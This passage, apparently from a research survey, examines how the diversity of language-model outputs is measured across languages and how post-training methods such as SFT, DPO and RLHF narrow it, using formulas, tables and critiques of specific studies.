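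Researchers can run a segmentation program before measuring diversity. *TalkMatrix* (2026), a system that produces dialogue for fictional characters, uses MeCab to split Japanese text before computing distinct-1 and distinct-2. Counting characters instead of words can change scores a lot. In the English–Japanese data set analysed in *Average Token Delay* (2023), the two languages have about the same number of words, but the Japanese text has twice as many characters as words.

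*mGPT* (2022) reports that its early multilingual model wrote stories with higher lexical diversity in Chinese than in English, French, German or Spanish, and suggests the writing system as the cause. But the Chinese stories were also the shortest, which by itself raises scores such as distinct-1.

Grammar also affects diversity scores. Turkish and Xhosa build words out of many parts, so texts in these languages contain more distinct word forms. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum, 2026) reports a moving-average type-token ratio, with a window of 500 words, of 0.80 for Xhosa, 0.73 for Turkish, 0.57 for French and 0.53 for Afrikaans. The paper uses these scores to measure grammatical complexity, and they are not evidence that Xhosa writers have more varied ideas.

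Length bias also affects other languages. According to *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), most models use more distinct words in Hindi than human authors do but have lower type-token ratios. Both can be true only if the models write longer texts, and longer texts usually have lower ratios.

Metrics of sentence structure need a parser trained on sentences that linguists have analysed by hand. The Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* page lists such data for 186 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in its November 2025 release. Even where data exist, the parser may be poor, which can make identical structures look different. Guan and colleagues trained four parsers on each of twelve languages. The best French parser linked and labelled 95.8% of words correctly, while the best Xhosa parser, with only 369 training sentences, managed 70.4%. If errors were independent, about 65% of ten-word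 French sentences would be entirely correct, compared with 3% of Xhosa ones.

Embedding scores are comparable across languages only if the same difference in meaning gives the same distance in each one. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested this in *S-DAT* by translating 100 English nouns into other languages and measuring the distance between each pair of nouns. The distances should stay the same because the meanings do. But embedding models trained for English gave inflated distances in other languages with the Latin alphabet, and the distances collapsed in languages with other scripts, such as Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Several multilingual models were also unstable. IBM's granite-embedding-278m-multilingual was the most consistent.

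The problem may be smaller in some models. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) measured the shared offset that inflates similarities in multilingual-e5-large-instruct, one of the models that Haase and colleagues found unstable. The offset's length was 0.849 for English sentences and 0.843 for a pool of ten languages, and its direction was nearly the same. The two results may be compatible, because Haase and colleagues rescaled each model's distances to match an older English scoring system, which can magnify small differences.

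Comparing answers across languages is harder still. In *LionGuard 2* (2025), the average similarity between English sentences and their Tamil translations ranged from 0.35 to 0.74, depending on the embedding model. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (2025) works around this by translating every text into English before embedding it, but this would remove some of the variety if the translator turned several different expressions into one common English phrase.

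Models sometimes drift into another language, and ordinary word counts still credit the foreign words as variety. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, had three commercial models write in six Southeast Asian languages. After a plain request, 2.8% of the words in the Indonesian texts were missing from an Indonesian dictionary, while 41.3% of the words in the Acehnese texts were missing from an Acehnese one. Their version of distinct-n credits only word sequences made up entirely of dictionary words. A text of ten different words, four of them from another language, scores 1.0 on ordinary distinct-1 but 0.6 on this version. Correct words missing from the dictionary also lose credit, so the measure depends on a good dictionary.

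Sinanta and colleagues then added 300 dictionary words and three human-written examples to each prompt. In Minangkabau, the share of words outside the dictionary fell from 37% to 6%, and native speakers' fluency ratings for five-word sentences rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. In Vietnamese, which the models already wrote well, these additions raised lexical diversity but lowered the fluency ratings of paragraphs from 4.7 to 3.5.

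*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that eight automatic judges gave identical content different marks depending on its language, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Scores that combine variety with quality, such as NoveltyBench's utility, are therefore not comparable between languages, even if counts of different answers are.

### Twenty-three models in 13 languages

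Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, extended the English study by Jiang and colleagues to Basque, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Brazilian Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese:

1. They selected 30 open-ended prompts per language, 390 in total, from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three human answers.
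2. They had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which gave 448,500 answers. The models came from the OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Aya Expanse families.
3. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of answers to the same prompt.

Averaging over pairs avoids pool-size bias, which would otherwise distort a comparison of 50 model answers with three human ones.

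Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for two from different models and 0.657 for two from different people. The gap of 0.200 between the same-model and human averages was statistically significant for every model, for every language, and for 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language.

Davey and colleagues compared one model with several people because people hear from many others but often consult a single model. This comparison suits the concern that relying on one chatbot narrows what people read, but it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than a person would, because the volunteers did not answer the same prompt repeatedly.

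Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the gap is then 0.093, just under half as large. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the human average. The other eight all include Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two very small models that often produced incoherent strings in languages other than English, and such strings score as diverse.

### How well the result holds up

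Davey and colleagues repeated the same-model comparison with two more embedding models to check that the gap wasn't caused by their choice of embedding model. They also measured the overlap between sets of character 4-grams, which works without embeddings or spaces between words.

| Measure of similarity | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
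| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| BGE-M3, first 500 characters | 0.857 | 0.723 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| Character 4-grams | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Character 4-grams, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 | 0.138 |

The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, so the rows capped at 500 characters test for length bias. The cap hardly changed the gap, but it is a crude control. It cut 80% of the model answers and only 38% of the human ones, so the capped rows often compare the opening of a model's answer with a complete human answer.

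Five of the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers included that reasoning in the text they embedded. The first 500 characters from these models are probably mostly reasoning, which users would not normally read. This can't explain the overall result, which also holds for the other model families.

The fairer comparison, of similarity between different models, has been tested less. Davey and colleagues measured it only with the OpenAI embeddings and without a length cap. The existence of a same-model gap is therefore well supported, but the size of the gap between different models is less certain.

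Basque is the exception, with the smallest same-model gap on every measure. The gap was 0.076 with the OpenAI embeddings and only 0.001 with character 4-grams. The paper reports a positive gap in all 13 languages, but 0.001 is effectively zero. Answers from different models were also less alike in Basque than answers from different people, and this reversal was statistically significant. This is poor evidence that models are inventive in Basque, because Davey and colleagues found that some of the small models' apparent diversity there came from incoherent text.

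The order of the other languages is unreliable. Russian has the largest gap when measured with OpenAI embeddings (0.270) but ranks eighth with character 4-grams, where Spanish ranks first. The prompts also differ between languages, so some of the variation may come from what the volunteers chose to ask about.

### What predicts the gap

Davey and colleagues used a regression to test four possible explanations for why the gap varies in size. The regression gives each model and each language its own baseline. Each coefficient in the table shows how much the gap changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

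| Predictor | How they measured it | OpenAI | BGE-M3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Quality of the model's translations from English | +0.036 | +0.038 | +0.039 |
| Resource level | Number of Wikipedia articles, on a log scale | +0.023 | +0.015 | +0.014 |
| Morphology | Type-token ratio of the same text in each language | +0.015 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Tokenization cost | Tokens needed for the same text, relative to English | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

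Competence is the only statistically significant factor. The gap is about 0.04 wider for each standard deviation increase in competence, which is roughly a fifth of the average gap measured with the OpenAI embeddings. The number of tokens a language needs has almost no effect, although Basque text needs 1.77 times as many as English.

The results for resource level and morphology are less conclusive. Each has only one value per language, and this version of the regression covers only ten languages because it omits English, Chinese and Japanese, so a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. In the OpenAI results, the coefficient for resource level is almost two-thirds as large as the one for competence.

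Davey and colleagues interpret the link with competence as a trade-off between performance and diversity. Some comparisons between families fit this view. Aya Expanse, trained specifically for many languages, gives less varied answers in most of them, and Qwen models' answers vary little in Chinese. Answers from OLMo 2 and Mistral models vary more.

However, the link almost disappears when the researchers average the results by language (a correlation of 0.06). It holds mainly within a language, where models that translate better also repeat themselves more. It doesn't mean that gaps are larger in the languages that models handle best.

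Incoherent text could explain part of the pattern, because a model that barely knows a language may write varied nonsense in it. To check, Davey and colleagues removed the 22 combinations in which fewer than 80% of answers were in the right language, and the coefficient for competence rose slightly, to about 0.044. But this check may miss much of the incoherent output, because a program that identifies languages doesn't test whether a text makes sense, and competence was almost unrelated to the share of answers in the right language, with a correlation of 0.15.

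Post-training is another possible cause. If a developer trains a model more heavily as an assistant in some languages, its translations in those languages could improve while its answers become more uniform. The regression's baselines cannot remove this effect, because it varies by both model and language. Davey and colleagues say that their data don't show that competence causes the loss of diversity. Calling the relationship a trade-off is premature, since that implies developers must give up one to gain the other.

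Each prompt has only about three human answers, so its human average is noisy, but the noise mostly cancels out over 390 prompts. The noise matters more for a single language, which has only about 90 human answers. The choice of languages is a bigger limitation, because ten of the 13 are European and none is Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Indonesian or South Asian. The study also includes no closed commercial models.

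### Reasoning in another language

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested whether changing the language in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering makes its final answers more varied. They began the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into the chosen language, then inserted an English phrase to make the model answer in English. Keeping every answer in English avoids most of the problems with comparing metrics across languages.

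The study tested four open-weight models in 15 languages, including English, on 100 NoveltyBench prompts. The models answered each prompt 15 times at a temperature of 0.6. The distinct score is the percentage of answers that NoveltyBench's classifier counts as different. In the mixed condition, the model reasoned once in each of the 15 languages.

| Model | English reasoning | Average of 14 other languages | Mixed | Quality out of 100, English → others |
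|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 43.7% | 96.8 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 38.0% | 96.9 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 46.5% | 97.4 → 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 95.8 → 93.6 |

Reasoning in another language raised the distinct score by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points on average, or about one more distinct answer out of 15. Mixing languages raised it by 11.5 to 15.2 points, or about two more. Reasoning in one other language lowered quality by an average of 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100.

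The gains varied by language. Chinese and Malay added little, while Hebrew raised Qwen3 8B's score from 28.6% to 41.3%. Answers tended to be more varied in languages whose internal representations in the model were further from those of English, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. Xu and Zhang suggest that each language leads the model into a different region of its "thinking space". Another possibility is that the model makes more reasoning errors in languages it handles poorly, and these errors make its answers vary.

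The quality scores can't settle this because GPT-4o mini graded each answer for following the instruction and for clarity, fluency and grammar, but not for accuracy. A fluent answer based on confused reasoning could still score well. Some losses in quality were also larger than the average, such as the fall from 95.8 to 89.2 when the DeepSeek model reasoned in Hebrew.

On 100 questions from Infinity-Chat, the gains from a single other language were smaller, between 0.5 and 6.6 points. Mixed reasoning beat the average of the non-English languages for all four models on both sets of prompts, but beat the best single language in only five of the eight comparisons. The Infinity-Chat quality scores for the three Qwen3 models are identical to their NoveltyBench scores in all 15 languages. This is almost certainly a copying error, so how much quality those models lose on Infinity-Chat is unknown.

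Xu and Zhang also tested mixed reasoning on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people about their beliefs. They measured how evenly a model's answers spread across the options, on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3 8B scored 40 with English reasoning, 53 when asked for a novel answer and 59 with mixed reasoning. For Qwen3 32B, asking for a novel answer scored higher than mixed reasoning, at 53 compared with 50, although Xu and Zhang report that mixed reasoning consistently scored highest. A more even spread doesn't mean that the answers match the views of any real population.

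## How training methods change diversity

Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than their base models, but researchers disagree about which stage of training causes this. Some attribute it to preference tuning and others to SFT, while a study from August 2026 traces the similarity of answers to the base model. Preference tuning and SFT can both make a model's output less varied, but through different mechanisms.

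### Why preference tuning amplifies a majority

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. RLHF turns such preferences into reward scores, usually with a rule called the Bradley–Terry model:

share who prefer A = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards. A share of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

Let s be the probability of A in the starting model and q its probability after training. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which for two answers is

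q × r_A + (1 − q) × r_B − β × [q ln(q/s) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

This expression peaks where its slope is zero, which gives

q/(1 − q) = s/(1 − s) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

The ideal model therefore multiplies its starting odds by exp(reward difference / β). If the starting odds are even and β is 0.1, the exponent is 4.05 and the new odds are 58 to 1. The model chooses A about 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer B.

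Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the same result holds for DPO. They also put it more simply: training raises the odds of people's preference to the power 1/β. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power lies between 10 and 100. With even starting odds, the ideal model chooses A this often:

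| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

The starting model does little to preserve diversity. If it gives A 10% of the time, training with 60% support for A and a β of 0.1 still raises that to 86.5%. Answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other, but a reward model seldom gives two different texts the same score. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, people have almost no preference between two synonyms, but the ideal model would still use one of them nearly every time.

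Amplifying the majority preference can also be useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. If 60% of raters chose A and the other 40% chose B because they misread the question, a model that gives A 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. But the formula amplifies the majority preference equally when the 40% hold a real minority view.

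### How SFT copies its sources

SFT does not amplify the most common answer in this way, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If 60% of the example answers choose A, the ideal model also chooses A 60% of the time. Any narrowing of the model's answers comes from the examples. If a base model compares time to a river in half its answers, and a developer fine-tunes it on answers from another model that makes this comparison 95% of the time, the fine-tuned model learns to make it 95% of the time too.

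Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of diversity to two further problems. The model neglects patterns that are rare in a small training set, and it forgets some of the variety it learned from its much larger pretraining data.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer studied the effect of entirely one-sided training signals. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of each model towards each side, using SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

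SFT soon made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics kept out of training. RLHF and DPO had the same effect. The models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to, and a weaker KL penalty added to this decline, as the formula predicts. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. This is more serious than a strong default, which a user can override by asking for another view.

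### The early case against RLHF

RLHF was the first suspected cause of reduced diversity, but the evidence from OpenAI's GPT-3 models was mixed. When users asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 tended to answer 97. OpenAI had fine-tuned this model on highly rated examples, without reinforcement learning. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and did not have this tendency. By early 2023, some researchers doubted that RLHF was particularly responsible, because its KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

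Others replied that a next-token test could miss larger repetitions. For example, a model that ends every story with a wedding can still assign substantial probability to many different words at each step. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) later separated variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

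The best-known evidence that RLHF reduces diversity comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT summaries, in both wording and meaning. The gap was much smaller across different posts. The measure based on classifying contradictions and entailments showed no meaningful difference in either case.

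As a further check, they drew 16 answers from the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. These answers varied across posts at least as much as with SFT alone. The reward model therefore can't be the only reason RLHF reduced that variety, and the way RLHF trains the model must have contributed.

Under the formula, a larger β should keep the model closer to its varied starting point, but when Kirk and colleagues raised β, per-prompt diversity fell. Training doesn't necessarily reach the formula's ideal solution. Dierking and colleagues probably came closer to it because their questions had only two answers, so they could calculate the average reward exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

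Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. They based their finding on summaries. In an initial test on general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference between the models, possibly because their metrics suit short texts and RLHF models write longer answers.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

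In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues measured each stage separately. They used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters:

- One was the base model.
- Three came from the Think line, which learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers applied SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers.
- Three came from the Instruct line, which answers directly. It went through the same three stages with different data.
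- Six were RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, truthfulness, instructions, stories and questions about values. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They removed any reasoning and scored the final answers with four metrics: EAD for wording, cosine distance between embeddings for meaning, the entailment classifier, and the Vendi Score.

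The table shows how each stage changed the average cosine distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines both lost about two-thirds of their semantic diversity, but at different stages of training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's 2.3 million SFT examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from more sources, including several GPT models.

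The two lines are hard to compare directly because developers started the Instruct line's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT. The 38% loss is therefore the net result of a first round of SFT that removed 62% of the diversity and a second that restored 24 percentage points. Broader data can restore some diversity to a model that has lost it, but this result doesn't show how much diversity a base model would lose if developers trained it only on the broader data.

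DPO reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having little diversity left to lose, but that explains only part of the gap. DPO removed 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity and 11% of Think's, so the gap is smaller in relative terms but still there. The two lines also used different preference data.

Reinforcement learning changed diversity little on average, but some of its effects were large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they also improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In writing stories they tied with the base model, while Think and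 Instruct beat it in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models may have kept so much diversity partly because training changed them little.

#### More words, fewer meanings

Post-training reduced diversity in meaning but not in vocabulary. Averaged over the tasks, the cosine distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. On stories, Think's cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Judged by wording alone, post-training would seem to have made the stories far more diverse.

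Think lost the most diversity on value questions (78%) and on TruthfulQA (79%), a test built around common misconceptions. Variety is most valuable on value questions, because people hold different views on them. On TruthfulQA, however, a vote among the 16 answers did worse than a single answer for every model, because the models often gave the same misconception.

#### The test with reasoning suppressed

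To test whether writing out their reasoning first makes Think models' answers alike, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. Diversity hardly changed at any stage, but accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems. The similarity therefore comes mostly from what the model has learned, not from the format of its answers.

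In two partial exceptions, the cosine distance rose without reasoning, by 0.046 on stories and by 0.025 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions with checkable rules. These increases recover about 14% and 16%, respectively, of what Think had lost. Running the model without reasoning puts it in a situation that its training never covered, and this test doesn't measure how varied the hidden reasoning was.

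#### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the diversity lost in post-training is only a loss of mistakes, because a base model gives many wrong answers and those answers vary. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of diversity across all answers with the loss among correct answers. For example, if post-training cuts the average distance between answers from 0.30 to 0.10 across all answers, and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones, half of the loss is real narrowing among correct answers.

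Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and, on two programming tests, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. An IFEval instruction such as "answer in three paragraphs" allows many correct answers, and post-training removed most of the variety among them. On HumanEval it mainly removed programs that didn't work, which fits the finding that preference-tuned models can have higher effective semantic diversity on code.

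When a model's correct answers become less diverse, it can gain less from voting, the common practice of sampling many answers and keeping the most frequent one. A fair test compares models of equal accuracy, such as Think with its reasoning suppressed and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, which both solved about 49% of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think.

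The study covers one model family at one size. The base model was sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0, which may have made it look less diverse and the losses of diversity look smaller. No experiment changed only the training data. The paper's abstract says that data composition determines the collapse, but its discussion says, more cautiously, that the two vary together.

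### Whether the sameness starts in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that SFT mostly reveals habits that a model learned in pretraining. They asked Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models 100 open-ended questions after each stage of post-training and sampled 50 answers per question. After SFT, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. But answers with different ideas can also be that similar, so a similarity above 0.7 doesn't by itself prove repetition.

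Their metaphor experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test. The tuned model still settled on a favourite image for four of the five topics, so the favourites must have come from pretraining.

Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data and counted how often its image appeared in 100 new answers. The image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers if it was already the model's most common image for the topic, and in 1% to 12% if it was the sixth most common. The model did not use implausible images, such as time as a sandwich, and kept describing time as a river.

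Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their own results don't support the second half of that claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in a training set of about a thousand examples. If a million training examples come from two teachers, the teachers' habits may recur often enough to teach a new model images it would not otherwise have favoured. The results of Fortier and Karouzos are therefore compatible.

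A change of prompt also narrowed the output of base models, without any further training. Given only the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", they compared time to rubber bands and worms as well as rivers. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its responses, and the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. A base model's diversity therefore depends on the kind of text the prompt resembles. Recent pretraining data may include text written by AI assistants, in which case the base models could have learned this narrowing from it.

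Measurements of the branching factor, which counts the likely next tokens at each step, support the same idea. Yang and colleagues found that base and aligned models differ most at the start of an answer, where the factor can be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an aligned one. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 effective openings and the aligned model 2.5. When the researchers gave a base model a short opening in the style of an aligned model, the base model's branching factor also dropped quickly.

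These results compare only the beginning and end of post-training. The study doesn't separate SFT from DPO and, according to Yang, uses the DPO version of OLMo 2 as the aligned model. Versions of Llama that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 were narrower still, with lower branching factors than ordinary aligned models at matched lengths on a multiple-choice test, even at the earliest positions.

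A low branching factor is compatible with the rise in word variety that Karouzos and colleagues found. With 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token answer still has about 83 million effective versions, which is enough to word one idea in many ways.

### Why the studies disagree

Guo and colleagues tested an earlier OLMo model on stories and found that SFT had almost no effect on the diversity of its vocabulary, sentence structure or meaning. DPO made its vocabulary more varied and its sentence structure less varied. In all six model families in their benchmark, the assistant versions also had more varied vocabulary, less varied sentence structure and somewhat less varied meanings than the base versions.

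The conflict with the 62% loss in Olmo 3 may come from how the two studies measured diversity. Guo and colleagues collected one story for each of many prompts, while Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 for each prompt. If SFT makes a model repeat itself on each prompt, its per-prompt diversity falls but its across-prompt diversity may hardly change. The task can't explain the conflict, because both studies took story prompts from the same Reddit collection and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and stories in the Olmo 3 study lost 63% of their semantic diversity over post-training.

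The training data differ too. The earlier OLMo learned from the Tülu 2 dataset, not from the reasoning of two teacher models. No one can say how much each difference matters without a study that applies both measurements to the same checkpoints.

Klypa and Cherednichenko found that per-prompt diversity clearly fell after SFT. They trained six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions whose answers all came from one OpenAI model. For the three models that had previously only been pretrained, average Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap between answers, rose from 11 to 24 (out of 100) on short stories and from 12 to 42 on short creative prompts. Quality ratings also rose.

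This result can be consistent with the growing word variety in Olmo 3, because EAD measures how many distinct words the answers use, while Self-BLEU measures how much the answers overlap. For example, a base model might write "the sea the sea the sea" and "my dog my dog my dog", which share no words but use only four distinct words out of 12. An assistant might write "time is a slow river" and "time is a wide river", which share four of their five words but use six distinct words out of ten. The assistant is more diverse by EAD and less diverse by Self-BLEU. Base models that repeat themselves within an answer could produce this pattern.

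Length and task probably explain the other disagreements. Kirk and colleagues found that preference tuning reduced word variety in short summaries, but Guo and colleagues found that it increased word variety in stories. Guo and colleagues also attribute the difference to the task.

Guo and colleagues tracked OLMo's pretraining checkpoints and found that vocabulary kept growing more varied as the model trained on more text. The diversity of sentence structure and meaning levelled off early, so more of the same data would probably not have made the model's stories more diverse in content.

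### What temperature can restore

Raising the temperature mainly restores variety in word choice. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it made the vocabulary of stories more varied with little loss of relevance to the prompt. Semantic diversity showed no consistent trend, and sentence structure became less varied in some models, especially OLMo and Falcon. Asking for more creativity made little difference. The models kept roughly the same ranking at every temperature, so comparing them at one temperature is reasonable.

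The amplification formula shows why raising the temperature is a poor way to restore diversity. If A and B were single tokens, it would take a temperature of 10 to turn odds of 58 to 1 back into the original 1.5 to 1. That temperature would also apply to every other token, so a word that the model gets right 99.9% of the time, against one wrong alternative, would come out right only 67% of the time. Text becomes incoherent at much lower temperatures. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a DPO model to 1.4, some of its stories broke down into strings that weren't words.

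### Changing the training

Slocum and colleagues propose to fix the objective itself. The KL penalty does two jobs, since it rewards the model for keeping its answers spread out and for staying close to the starting model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight, α for spread and β for closeness. The ideal odds become

new odds = starting odds^(β/α) × preference odds^(1/α)

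If two answers start out equally likely and A has 60% support, the trained model chooses A 98% of the time at the usual α of 0.1, 88% at 0.2 and 60% at 1. Raising α works like raising a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens, so it can make a rarer story more likely without making a misspelled word more likely. In a test on 100 stories about a doctor, the method added about as much variety as DPO at a temperature of 1.4, with far fewer broken words. It worked best at settings between ordinary DPO and full proportional representation, because too much variety lowered quality.

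Stance-distribution matching, a method from Dierking and colleagues, lets a developer specify how often each view should appear. In their experiments, it moved the model's default answers closer to the target while the reward on a separate trait still improved. They also found that briefly training a model to recognise which answer expresses which view restored much of its lost ability to argue the other side and left its default answers mostly unchanged.

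For SFT, Klypa and Cherednichenko developed TOFU, a loss function with two parts. The first calculates the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. For example, if the word in the training answer is "river" and the model gives it a probability of 60%, a sharpening setting of 0.5 raises that to 78% in the copy. Training then pushes the word up about half as hard and leaves more probability for "thief" and "weaver". The second part gives more weight to low-probability tokens. At a typical setting, a token with a probability of 10% counts about 40 times as much as one with a probability of 90%.

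The table averages the paper's results over all six models. GEM uses only the first part and focal loss only the second. Lower overlap means more diversity, and quality is scored from 0 to 5.

| Training | Word overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Word overlap, short prompts | Quality, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard SFT | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
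| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |

TOFU halved the Self-BLEU overlap while lowering quality by less than 0.2 points. It also produced more distinct answers on NoveltyBench than the other methods did, which is better evidence of more diverse content because Self-BLEU measures only wording. Another method had the lowest overlap, about 4 on stories, but its quality fell below that of the models before SFT.

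On the GSM8K math problems, Qwen2.5-Math 7B found at least one correct solution to 88.0% of problems when trained with TOFU, up from 81.7% with standard SFT. But the share of its individual attempts that were correct fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, a larger loss than the paper suggests. TOFU is therefore a better choice than standard SFT for someone who can check many attempts, but not for someone who asks only once.

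Klypa and Cherednichenko did not test whether the added variety survives later reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 results give some reason to doubt it, since the Instruct line still had 62% of the base model's semantic diversity after SFT but ended with slightly less than the Think line.

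## How alike different models are

Post-training may narrow the range of each model's answers, but users could still find variety by switching models if different models give different answers. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing models' answers to open-ended prompts and by checking whether models make the same mistakes on questions with a right answer.

### Alpha, beta and gamma

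Ecologists describe the diversity of a region at three levels, which they label with Greek letters. Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same levels to a group of models that have each answered one prompt many times:

- Alpha is the per-prompt diversity of each model, averaged over the models.
- Beta is between-model diversity. The researchers average the embeddings of each model's answers to get its centre, then measure how far apart the centres are.
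- Gamma is the diversity of all the answers pooled together.

Suppose that in one pair of models, the first always compares time to a river and the second always compares it to a thief. In another pair, both models use each image half the time. Rao's quadratic entropy measures diversity as the expected distance between two randomly drawn answers. If the two metaphors are 0.3 apart, pooled diversity (gamma) is 0.15 for both pairs. In the first pair, within-model diversity (alpha) is 0 and between-model diversity (beta) is 0.15, so a user who switches models gets a new image. In the second pair, alpha is 0.15 and beta is 0, so switching is no more likely to produce a new image than asking the same model again.

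When embeddings have length 1, cosine distance ties the levels together:

average distance between answers from models A and B = (alpha of A + alpha of B) / 2 + (distance between their centres)² / 2

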